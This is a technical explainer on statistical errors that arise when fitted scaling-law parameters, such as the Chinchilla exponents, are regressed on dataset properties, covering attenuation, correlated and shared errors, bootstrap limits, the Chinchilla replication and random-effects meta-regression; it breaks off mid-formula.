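# Statistical pitfalls in regressing fitted scaling-law parameters on other measured quantities

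## Two-stage studies of scaling laws and the errors they carry

A scaling law is a formula that gives the performance of an AI model as a function of its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Performance usually means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in one of these resources cuts the loss, or the part of it that training can still remove, by the same factor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described the loss as a sum of two such terms, one for model size and one for training steps.

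Laboratories fit scaling laws to small training runs to plan large ones. Researchers have also begun to use the fitted parameters as data. They fit one law per dataset, then ask whether some property of the text explains why the exponents differ. These exponents are estimates, each with an error, but standard regression software treats them as exact. Economists and political scientists faced the same problem decades ago with price elasticities and survey averages, and they developed most of the available corrections.

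### The Chinchilla form

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To the final losses they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The field calls it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same team built on the strength of its results.

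E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite training data. A and B scale these penalties, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the model size therefore multiplies A/N^α by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, whatever the starting size.

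For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The constant E makes up almost nine-tenths of this loss, and the exponents affect only the remaining 0.25 or so. An error of 0.05 in E is 3 percent of E but a fifth of that remainder, which is one reason the exponents are hard to estimate precisely.

Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line: log(B/D^β) = log B − β log D. The exponent β is therefore the negative of the line's slope.

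Researchers disagree about whether exponents really differ between datasets. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable statistics of a text, so texts with different statistics can have different exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that details of architecture and data change only the coefficients, not the exponents. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), an exponent can also depend on how researchers pre-process the data. If the universality hypothesis is right, the scatter in exponents fitted to comparable models is mostly estimation error, and regressing those exponents on another quantity mostly fits noise.

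### Three curves and one line

In a hypothetical two-stage study, a researcher has three datasets, each with a complexity score, and trains models on increasing amounts of each. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the irreducible loss is known and already subtracted.

| Dataset | Complexity score | Remaining loss at 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 1.00, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.40 |
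| News | 2 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fiction | 3 | 1.00, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.26 |

The first stage is the three separate fits that produce the last column. In the second stage, the researcher regresses the exponent (the outcome) on the complexity score (the predictor) by finding the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Each dataset is one unit, or data point, in this second stage. The slope is −0.07, so each additional point of complexity goes with an exponent lower by 0.07.

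That slope's standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the whole study were repeated. The software calculates it from the scatter of the points about the line and gives 0.017, so the slope is about four standard errors from zero. The p-value, the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if the true slope were zero, is 0.15. With hundreds of points, four standard errors would mean a p-value below 0.0001. The p-value is much larger here because it depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of fitted coefficients. Three points and two coefficients, the slope and intercept, leave only one degree of freedom, which gives very little evidence about how noisy the points are.

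This calculation ignored the errors of the exponents. If new training runs typically moved each exponent by 0.03, first-stage noise alone would give the slope a standard error of √2 × 0.03/2, or 0.021, because the slope is half the difference between the exponents for fiction and code. That is larger than the printed standard error of 0.017, which is supposed to cover every source of noise. The printed value is so small because the three points happened to fall close to a line.

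### Sampling error and systematic error

The 0.03 in the example is a sampling error, the part of an estimate's error that would change if somebody repeated the runs. Researchers commonly measure it with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, with replacement, refit the law, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the refitted values is the standard error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) did this with 240 data points reconstructed from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, and found a standard error of 0.02 for both α and β.

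Repeating the same fitting procedure does not remove its systematic error. The refit put β at 0.366, four standard errors above the original estimate of 0.285. The original optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting values, had stopped too early. Bootstrapping with the same optimiser could not expose this fault, and it made the published intervals far too narrow because the bootstrap fits barely moved from their starting values.

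Some systematic errors in the first stage do not affect the slope estimated in the second. In another of the Chinchilla team's methods, the analyst fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, reads off the best model size, and then regresses the logarithm of that size on the logarithm of compute. This is a two-stage study with compute budgets as units. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to artificial data without noise and still gets wrong answers, because the true curve is not a parabola. With the Chinchilla exponents and model sizes spread from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, the error in the best size is about 4 percent at every budget, so it shifts the intercept of the final line but not the slope. An error that grew with the budget would have changed the slope.

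Many second-stage results depend on how large the sampling error is relative to the real differences between units. The reliability, written λ, is the share of the observed variance that is real. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) provides an example. Its exponent describes how fast the influence of earlier words fades with distance and is not one of the Chinchilla pair, but the arithmetic is the same. Across ten collections of text, the estimated exponents have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a typical standard error of about 0.10, so λ is roughly 1 − 0.10²/0.15², or 0.56. The true reliability is probably lower, since Barenholtz attributes part of the remaining spread to noise in the scrambled text used as a baseline.

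### Four error structures

A standard error of 0.10 can barely affect the second-stage results or ruin them, depending on where the estimate enters the regression and whether the units share a source of error.

| Case | First stage | Role of the estimate | What goes wrong | Do more units cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fit per unit | Outcome | Less precision; printed standard errors may be wrong | Largely |
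| 2 | One fit per unit | Predictor | Slope shrinks towards zero | No |
| 3 | One fit per unit gives both variables | Outcome and predictor | Linked errors create or distort a slope | No |
| 4 | One fit or one set of tasks for all units | Either | Printed standard errors leave out the shared error | No |

In Case 1, the estimate is the outcome of the second regression. The invented example is of this kind, and so is *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024), which regresses the parameters of five fitted laws on how well each dataset compresses. *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates* (Lewis and Linzer, 2005) gives the standard treatment. A point's distance from the line combines the estimate's sampling error with the unit's real departure from the trend. If ω_i is the standard error of unit i and σ² is the variance of the real departures,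 the total variance is σ² + ω_i². The slope is right on average, but when the ω_i differ, more precise estimates should get more weight and ordinary standard errors can mislead. Meta-regression, which medical statisticians use to compare clinical trials, starts from the same sum of variances. All this assumes that a unit's sampling error is unrelated to its predictor and to the errors of other units, an assumption that fails in Cases 3 and 4.

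In case 2, the estimate is the predictor, as when a researcher uses fitted exponents to predict how well models do on a later test. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (Yang, McFowland and colleagues, 2020) sets out the algebra for predictors that come from a machine-learning model, and the same algebra applies here. Let the true relation be Y = bX + ε, and let the researcher observe X̂ = X + e, where e is independent of X and ε. Substituting gives Y = bX̂ + (ε − be). Because e is in both the predictor and the noise term, the two are correlated, and the estimated slope tends to λb instead of b, where λ = Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(e)). This shrinkage toward zero is called attenuation.

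With a reliability of 0.56, a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.56. A sample of ten thousand units would still give 0.56, with a very narrow confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) around the wrong number. In a regression with several predictors, error in one can bias the coefficients of the others up or down.

The remedy is to model the error explicitly, as Gawande (1997) does in *Generated regressors in linear and nonlinear models* for a study of trade barriers. The predictor in that study used import elasticities from earlier work, with standard errors between 0.07 and 118. In the simplest model, the correction raised the coefficient from 0.166 to 0.221 but lowered the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error from 1.6 to 0.4. The uncorrected result had looked significant only because it ignored the error in the elasticities.

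**In the third case, both variables come from the same fit.** The parameters of a scaling law trade off against each other, because raising E, B and β together can leave the curve almost unchanged. The original Chinchilla fit has B = 411 and the refit has B = 2,085, yet at 100 billion tokens E + B/D^β is 2.00 in the original and 2.01 in the refit. So if noise raises E in one dataset's fit, it tends to raise β as well, and a plot of β against E across datasets will slope upwards even if the true values are unrelated. Adding more datasets makes this false trend clearer.

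Exponents fitted separately to the same text can have correlated errors. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares two exponents that its theory relates, and computes both from the same corpora, so an unusual batch of documents can shift both estimates at once. Wayne Fuller's 1987 textbook covers the relevant theory of measurement error in both variables, which requires the covariance of the two errors as well as their sizes.

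Economists call a predictor computed from an earlier estimation a generated regressor. Bhattacharya (2020), in *Quantile regression with generated dependent variable and covariates*, traces the literature to Pagan (1984) and to Murphy and Topel (1985), who pointed out that ignoring the first step gives incorrect standard errors. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, complained that economists still often treated such regressors as exact.

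The software calculates the standard error of the slope from the scatter about the line, but a shared error moves all the points together and need not add to that scatter. Suppose that noise specific to each unit contributes 0.10/√n to the standard error, with n units, and the shared source contributes 0.03. At 25 units the software reports 0.020 and the true figure is 0.036. At 2,500 units it reports 0.002 and the true figure is still 0.030. Only a better first stage, with more runs or more test tasks, reduces the shared contribution. As with the parabolas, a shared error that adds the same amount to every unit affects only the intercept, while one that stretches or compresses the scale changes the slope.

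A study can fall under two headings at once, as studies of AI time horizons do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Each AI has its own success curve, and the horizons are the outcome in a regression on release date. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates 26 horizons that are all based on the same 228 tasks.

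### The order of work

Analysts need to classify the error before correcting it, because a correction for one error structure can be useless for another. For example, weighting units by their precision helps when the fitted exponent is the outcome of the second regression, but it doesn't remove attenuation when the exponent is the predictor. The classification depends on whether the estimate is the outcome or a predictor, and on whether one bad run, one corpus or one task could have changed more than one number in that regression.

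The next step is to obtain the first-stage errors. Some papers report standard errors. If a paper does not, the analyst can bootstrap the original runs or retrain with new random seeds, and should keep the covariances between any parameters that the second stage uses together. None of these errors captures systematic error, so it is worth refitting with another functional form or optimiser to see how much the exponents change.

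The class determines the correction. An estimated outcome calls for meta-regression or a robust standard error. An estimated predictor calls for an errors-in-variables method like the one Gawande used, and if both variables are parameters from the same fit, that method should also include their covariance. When the estimates for every unit come from one source, it is often simplest to bootstrap both stages together, redrawing the shared runs or tasks each time and recomputing the final slope from the new estimates.

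Last, the analyst should check how much the result depends on any single dataset. Few studies of this kind have many datasets, and no correction adds degrees of freedom. In the invented example, leaving out fiction changes the slope from −0.07 to −0.10, and leaving out code changes it to −0.04.

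## How well each exponent is known: errors and biases of the first fit

An exponent fitted to five runs over a wide range of scales can be more certain than one fitted to ten runs over a narrow range. The formula for the error of a slope shows why. Suppose again that the analyst knows the irreducible loss E and has subtracted it. The logarithm of the remaining loss then falls in a straight line against x, the natural logarithm of the number of training tokens, and the variance of the fitted slope is

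σ² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

Here x_i is the value of x for run i, x̄ is the mean over runs, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the logged losses. For five runs at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens, the sum is 4.8. If σ is 0.02, the standard error of the exponent is 0.009. Training every model twice lowers it to 0.006. Spacing the five runs by factors of four instead, from 1 to 256 billion tokens, lowers it to below 0.005.

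### Noise between training runs

Some of σ comes from the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameter values and the order of its training data. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027, and almost none of it came from the limited size of the test text. With higher learning rates (larger steps in training) or smaller batches, the noise was up to three times as large.

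The figure varies between set-ups. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a model of 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. Changing only the initial values or only the data order produced almost as much variation as changing both, so fixing one of them barely reduces the variation. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation at 111 million parameters, except at the highest constant learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked during training and never fully recovered. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) provides a larger set of runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, and identifies outliers among them.

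Repeating large runs takes a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests using the variation among the last few checkpoints (saved states) of a single run instead. But those checkpoints all share the same initial values and data order, so it makes sense to compare their variation with real seed noise on a small model first.

An error of size s in the loss L becomes an error of roughly s/(L − E) in log(L − E). A seed error of 0.0027 becomes 0.3 percent when the remaining loss, L − E, is 1, and 1.1 percent when it is 0.25, as it is for Chinchilla. The largest runs have the most leverage on the slope and the noisiest logarithms, but an unweighted straight-line fit does not account for the difference in noise. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that fitting a straight line to the logarithms is very common, and they advise against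 it for this reason.

### Estimating the irreducible loss as well

In practice nobody knows E. If the analyst subtracts a value that is too small by δ, the supposed remaining loss is R + δ, where R = B/D^β is the true one. On a log-log plot its slope is

−β × R/(R + δ)

The fitted exponent is too small, and the error grows as the runs get larger and R shrinks. Omitting E is the extreme case, where δ = E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without E for six models of the Pythia family, and the exponents differ by nearly a factor of two.

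The usual remedy is to estimate all the parameters together. The errors then come from a covariance matrix,

s² (JᵀJ)⁻¹

where s² is the variance of the residuals (the sum of their squares divided by the number of runs minus the number of parameters). J has one row per run and one column per parameter, and each entry is the change in the predicted loss per unit change in that parameter. For L = E + B/D^β the columns are 1, D^−β and −B D^−β ln D. The diagonal of the matrix gives the squared standard errors, and the other entries give the covariances.

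Over a short range of D, a combination of two of these columns nearly equals the third, so the data cannot distinguish a high floor with a steep approach from a low floor with a gentle approach. The table gives the formula's results for five runs, evenly spaced on a log scale, with B = 2,085, β = 0.366 and a seed noise of 0.0027.

| Training tokens | Standard error of β, E known | Standard error of β, E fitted | Correlation between the errors of E and β |
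|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 billion | 0.0017 | 0.0064 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 to 32 billion | 0.0033 | 0.026 | 0.99 |

Narrowing the fitted range from two factors of ten to one roughly doubles the error in the exponent when E is known and quadruples it when E is fitted. These numbers are optimistic because they apply only if the formula is exactly right and seeds are the only source of noise.

*Skaling* (2026) also describes E as weakly identified and proposes fitting the differences between pairs of runs, in which E cancels. This gave better extrapolations for the Chinchilla formula, but it can't add information about E. With squared errors and every pair included, the method is algebraically the same as fitting E freely, so any gain must come from the choice of pairs. *Skaling* notes that its choice gives more weight to the extremes of the grid.

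Sometimes the best-fitting E is zero, or the software's lower limit, because noise cancels the slight curvature that would reveal the floor. The exponent then takes its shrunken value, and a program that treats E as fixed at the limit prints the small standard error from the "E known" column. If the program fits log E instead, the corresponding column of J goes to zero and the matrix has no usable inverse. Resampling the runs doesn't necessarily help, because some resamples end at zero and others at a sensible floor, so the exponents form two clusters and their standard deviation is meaningless. An analyst who sees this should report how often E reaches the limit and refit with E held at several plausible values.

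Plausible floors can vary widely. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a single power law of compute with an assumed floor of 1.042, and shows that the exponent depends on that assumption. Fitting a formula with two power-law terms to the same losses gives a floor of 0.106.

### Intervals from the covariance matrix

Parameters such as B must be positive, so programs often fit their logarithms. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, computes intervals from such a fit by simulation. It draws 1,000 sets of parameters from a normal distribution with the fitted covariance matrix, converts each set back to the original units, and uses the middle 95 percent of each parameter's values as its interval. This keeps the correlations between parameters and allows asymmetric intervals.

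A normal approximation to the uncertainty in the fitted parameters assumes that the fitting error rises like a smooth bowl around its minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, mapped the parameter values that fit almost equally well and found a long, curved region. A normal distribution covers the middle of such a region but misses the ends. In one of their artificial examples, two fits both came within 1 percent of the lowest possible fitting error. At 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75.

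An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval can allow more than a one percent increase in the sum of squares. In a least-squares fit of five parameters to 240 runs, the interval for one parameter includes every value that keeps the sum of squares within about 1.7 percent of its minimum. With 30 runs, the figure is 17 percent.

### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap does not require a bowl-shaped surface, and it gives the covariances directly. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) refits its scaling law to 1,500 resampled sets of runs and plots each pair of parameters against each other. Most of the correlations are weak. One coefficient is almost uncorrelated with the rest because no other term in the formula can produce the curvature it describes. Parameters in scaling fits are often strongly correlated, but not always, so the correlations need to be checked for each fit.

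The bootstrap has to resample whole runs, not individual checkpoints. Li and colleagues found that including mid-training checkpoints sometimes made fits more stable, but checkpoints from one run share a seed and a data order, so they are not independent. Resampling twenty of them as if they were separate runs could make the standard errors more than four times too small.

The bootstrap also needs enough runs. With five runs and three parameters, about one resample in ten contains only one or two distinct runs, too few to determine the curve. Almost half contain exactly three, which the curve can usually fit perfectly. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a slope to only three points and called the bootstrap "essentially degenerate". They interpret the resulting error bar as uncertainty about the choice of fitting window. For samples this small, one can instead add noise to the fitted curve and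 refit, with the noise level estimated from repeated seeds.

Some published intervals leave out the error of the fit. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) draws 10,000 bootstrap samples of its test configurations but keeps the fitted laws fixed. It acknowledges that the resulting intervals don't include uncertainty from training seeds or from the fitting. They therefore can't be used as standard errors for the exponents.

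A bootstrap over runs also misses errors that all the runs share. Ajroldi and colleagues used the same data stream and seed in nearly all their experiments. If that data order happened to favour large models, every resample would have the same bias.

Bayesian methods can also express this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a neural network trained on artificial scaling curves to predict a range of losses at larger scales, but a second-stage regression would need the uncertainty of the exponent. Fitting the usual formula with an explicit prior on E would provide that and keep E away from zero, though the exponent would then depend partly on the prior.

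### The Chinchilla replication

In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted all five parameters of the Chinchilla formula at once. From the exponents they calculated a = β/(α + β), the power with which the best model size grows with compute, and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for it.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which gives an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required 2,500 times the 240 runs in the reconstructed data, or 600,000 runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

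The early stopping that narrowed the intervals happened because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which left the optimiser with a very small quantity to minimise. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text of the paper, which further worsened the published law's fit to the data. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone inflates the term B/D^β by 13 percent. The rounding affected anyone who copied the formula, but not the intervals.

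The refitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with standard errors of 0.03 for E, 125 for A, 1,293 for B and 0.02 for each exponent. It implies a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. The faulty fit implied about 70.

By then other researchers had used the faulty values to plan small models, to estimate carbon footprints and to argue that training data was running out. Besiroglu and colleagues list these cases along with several from their own research institute, Epoch AI. None of these researchers could have detected the problem from the published standard errors.

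### The range of scales

If the formula is slightly wrong, the fitted exponent is an average over the fitted range. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) tests this by fitting each half of every fitting interval separately. The later half gave a smaller exponent in every case, although each half covered only about a factor of two. A straight line had fitted the full intervals well, so a high R² (the share of variance that a fit explains) is poor evidence of a constant exponent.

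*On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits the reconstructed Chinchilla data one model size at a time. The data exponents range from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.085 once two extreme values are removed. The paper concludes that β varies with model size, but noise could account for much of the spread. Each size has only about five runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from a colour scale, which limits the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. By the same calculation as in the table above, errors of that size would give each exponent a standard error of 0.02 if the runs cover a hundredfold range of data, and 0.10 if they cover a tenfold range.

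In other cases the researcher can see where the power law ends. Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to infer magnetic properties from images and averaged twenty networks per point to suppress seed noise. The power law broke down beyond about 28,000 training images. For one of the three properties, the likely cause was the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic, which averaging more networks would not have fixed.

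### The training recipe

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, show how much an exponent can change while its confidence interval stays narrow. They investigated why *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.88, while Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. They imitated the older paper's set-up, then corrected one feature at a time, on two datasets.

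| Training recipe | Exponent on RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Exponent on OpenWebText2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the older study | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) |
| Also counts the computation in the last layer | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) |
| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Also lowers the learning rate over each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) |
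| Constant learning rate, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) |

To compute the intervals, Porian and colleagues added realistic noise to the losses at each compute budget, drew a smooth curve through them, located the minimum and repeated this many times. They then fitted the power law to each set of simulated minima. The interval for the fourth recipe, 0.56 to 0.59, still does not overlap the fifth's, 0.49 to 0.50, because each interval covers only the noise under one recipe. R² does not show how accurate an exponent is either, since it is above 0.99 in every row.

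The corrections change the exponent because the faults affected small models more than large ones. A fault that affected all sizes in the same proportion would have left the exponent unchanged. The warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, was the same length for all models, so it took up too much of the small models' training. Ignoring the last layer missed about 10 percent of the computation in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest.

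In the table, exponents for the two datasets differ by at most 0.03 under any one recipe, and their intervals overlap, whereas exponents from different recipes differ by more than 0.3. A second-stage regression on exponents from a single recipe may therefore be sound even if the recipe is poor, but one that combines exponents from different papers will mostly pick up differences in recipe.

The way parameters are counted can also change the fitted exponent. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the sizes of the Chinchilla models and refitted the law. Multiplying every size by the same number changed A but barely changed α. Adding the same number to every size, from about −40 million to +40 million, moved α from 0.199 to 0.481. The smallest model has only 42 million parameters, so the addition greatly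 distorts the small sizes and barely affects the large ones. Including or excluding the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, is a milder version of this change. However, three plausible ways of counting the Chinchilla parameters, which differ by up to 15 percent, gave practically the same law.

### Choices in the fit

Even when the runs and the counts are fixed, the exponent depends on how the analyst fits the curve. The table lists values of β that different analyses obtained from the Chinchilla runs.

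| Analysis | Runs | β (standard error, where reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without five outliers | 240 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the outliers | 245 | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Czech and colleagues, squared errors of the loss | 217 | 0.459 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared errors of the log loss | 217 | 0.443 |
| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 217 | 0.408 |

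The Huber loss weights large errors less heavily than squared error does. The five outliers had very little training data for their size, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models trained with similar compute. These five runs, two percent of the total, moved β by four of its original standard errors. Leaving them out is defensible because the formula cannot describe them, but the standard error of 0.02 depends on that decision.

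Part of the difficulty is numerical. In an artificial example, Czech and colleagues found that the fitting error was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive in its steepest direction than in its flattest. An optimiser can settle the exponents and stop before it has settled A and B. Their solution uses the fact that, once α and β are fixed, the best E, A and B follow from ordinary linear regression. The program then has to search over only two numbers. (Their method also avoids the bias of parabola fits at fixed compute.)

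Researchers usually start the optimiser from many points and keep the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei tested this precaution with an algorithm that divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates the lowest error any point in a box could achieve, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit. On four published sets of runs, a standard grid of 3,125 starting points produced fitting errors between 2 and 180 percent above the true minimum. Li and colleagues found that a search started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published values ended almost exactly at those values, although a full grid found a better fit.

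The formula matters too. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form and obtained α = 0.281, with a standard error of 0.05. They then fitted the form from *Skaling*,

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

and obtained α = 0.491, with a standard error of 0.03. These two numbers are not estimates of the same thing. With unlimited data, the remaining loss in the second formula falls with the power αk, and k was 0.41, so the comparable exponent is 0.20. Pooling the values of α from the two formulas would be a mistake in the definition of the variable, which no correction for measurement error can repair.

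The same study allows a rough comparison between the error from a wrong formula and seed noise. On 1.7-billion-parameter models held out from the fit, the Chinchilla form predicted the losses with a root-mean-square error of 0.0174, and the *Skaling* form with 0.0056. The seed noise was 0.0027, measured on a much smaller model.

Readers often can't tell which choices went into a fit. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described the curve fitting, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided the measured scores or model checkpoints. Many did not give the number of data points behind each law. Most of those that did had fewer than 50 points per law, and some had as few as four.

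### What the first stage must hand on

For a second-stage regression, the first stage should report all the fitted parameters for each dataset or model, not just the exponents. The values should be unrounded and come with their full covariance matrix, because the errors in A and α are correlated, as are those in E and β.

Researchers should also report the number of independent runs and the range of model sizes and token counts for each fit. Differences in range can create a false result in the second-stage regression. Small datasets run out of text early, so researchers may fit them over a lower range than large ones. If the exponent drifts with scale, small and large datasets will then have different fitted exponents even if their true curves are identical, and any property that correlates with dataset size will appear to explain the difference. Refitting every dataset over the range they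 all share removes this problem but makes the standard errors larger.

Finally, each exponent needs a second estimate from a different procedure, such as another objective, another formula with a comparable exponent, or a fit without the smallest models. It is better to run the second stage twice, once with each set of exponents, than to add the gap between the estimates to the covariance matrix, which would treat the gap as random error. Shifting all the exponents by the same amount doesn't change the slope, but a procedure that raises some and lowers others may move the slope outside its confidence interval.

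## Regressions with the fitted exponent as the outcome

Studies that try to explain why exponents differ between datasets use the fitted exponent as the outcome of the second regression. Most of the difficulty is in getting the slope's standard error right.

### The model

Let β_j be the true data exponent of dataset j, and x_j some property of its text, such as how well it compresses. Suppose that

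β_j = δ0 + δ1·x_j + η_j

where η_j is real scatter, the distance of the true exponent from the line, with variance τ². The researcher sees only the estimate, β_j + e_j, where the estimation error e_j has variance s_j² (the squared standard error from the first stage). So the second stage actually fits

estimate_j = δ0 + δ1·x_j + η_j + e_j

and the ordinary least-squares slope works out as

δ1 + Σ(x_j − x̄)(η_j + e_j) / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

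If η_j and e_j both average zero whatever the value of x_j, the second term also averages zero, and the estimated slope is right on average. A first-stage fit that tends to underestimate β on complex text would break this condition, and no weighting scheme would correct the resulting bias.

The errors do reduce precision. If every dataset has the same s, the standard error of the slope grows by a factor of √(1 + s²/τ²). When s equals τ, the increase is 41 percent, the same loss of precision as discarding half the datasets.

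Errors in the fitted exponents also lower R². The explained variance stays the same while the total variance rises by s², so R² is multiplied by the outcome's reliability. With the reliability of 0.56 estimated earlier for Barenholtz's exponents, even an exact relation would give an R² of about 0.56. A low R² is therefore weak evidence that a property explains little. Estimating how far τ² falls when x is added to the regression is more informative.

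If the s_j differ, the variance about the line, τ² + s_j², also differs from point to point, and the usual standard error from ordinary least squares can be too small. The risk is greatest when the noisiest estimates lie at the ends of the range of x, where they have the most influence on the slope.

### Why weighting by 1/s_j² can backfire

The efficient weight for each squared residual is generally 1/(τ² + s_j²), which makes estimates with smaller standard errors count for more. Lewis and Linzer cite Saxonhouse (1976) among those who recommended the simpler weight 1/s_j², but this is correct only if τ² is zero, meaning that perfectly measured exponents would all fall exactly on the line.

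Suppose τ is 0.05 and two datasets have standard errors of 0.01 and 0.05. The efficient weights give the more precise dataset about twice the influence of the other. Weights of 1/s_j² give it 25 times the influence, although its true exponent is just as likely to lie off the line as the other's. A few well-measured datasets then almost entirely determine the slope.

Lewis and Linzer measured the damage in simulations with 30 units and a true slope of 1. The table shows a case that should favour weighting, because sampling error made up 70 percent of the variance around the regression line and the largest sampling variance was typically about 200 times the smallest.

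| Method | Actual spread of the slope | Average printed standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| Ordinary least squares, Efron standard error | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| Weights of 1/s_j² | 0.228 | 0.158 |
| Weights of 1/(τ² + s_j²), with τ² estimated | 0.189 | 0.174 |

Every method gave the right slope on average. Weighting by 1/s_j² gave the least precise estimates, and their actual standard error was 44 percent larger than the printed one. Across the simulations, this weighting beat ordinary least squares only when sampling error made up at least 80 to 90 percent of the variance about the line. When sampling error was a small part of the variance but differed greatly between units, the slope errors were about twice as large with weighting as with ordinary least squares.

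The Efron standard error in the table estimates the variance at each point from that point's own residual, scaled up to account for the point's leverage. It doesn't need the s_j, so it is useful when a paper reports exponents without standard errors. Lewis and Linzer recommend it for small samples, though their simulated samples had 30 units, more than most studies of scaling exponents have.

### Random-effects meta-regression

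The last row of the table uses a method that Hanushek (1974) proposed for regressions whose outcome is itself a regression coefficient. Meta-analysts call the same model a random-effects meta-regression, where the random effects are the η_j.

The analyst starts with an ordinary least-squares fit to the k datasets and keeps the residuals r_j. Their sum of squares contains both real scatter and estimation error, and on average it equals

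(k − 2)τ² + Σ(1 − h_j)s_j²

Here h_j is the leverage of dataset j, a measure of how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself. For a line with one predictor, it is 1/k + (x_j − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)². Solving for τ² gives the estimate

τ̂² = [Σr_j² − Σ(1 − h_j)s_j²] / (k − 2)

With few datasets, τ̂² can come out negative, which means the points lie closer to the line than expected from their standard errors. The analyst then sets τ̂² to zero, which restores the weights 1/s_j².

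Otherwise the analyst refits the line with weights w_j = 1/(τ̂² + s_j²). The conventional variance of the new slope is

V = 1/Σw_j(x_j − x̄_w)²

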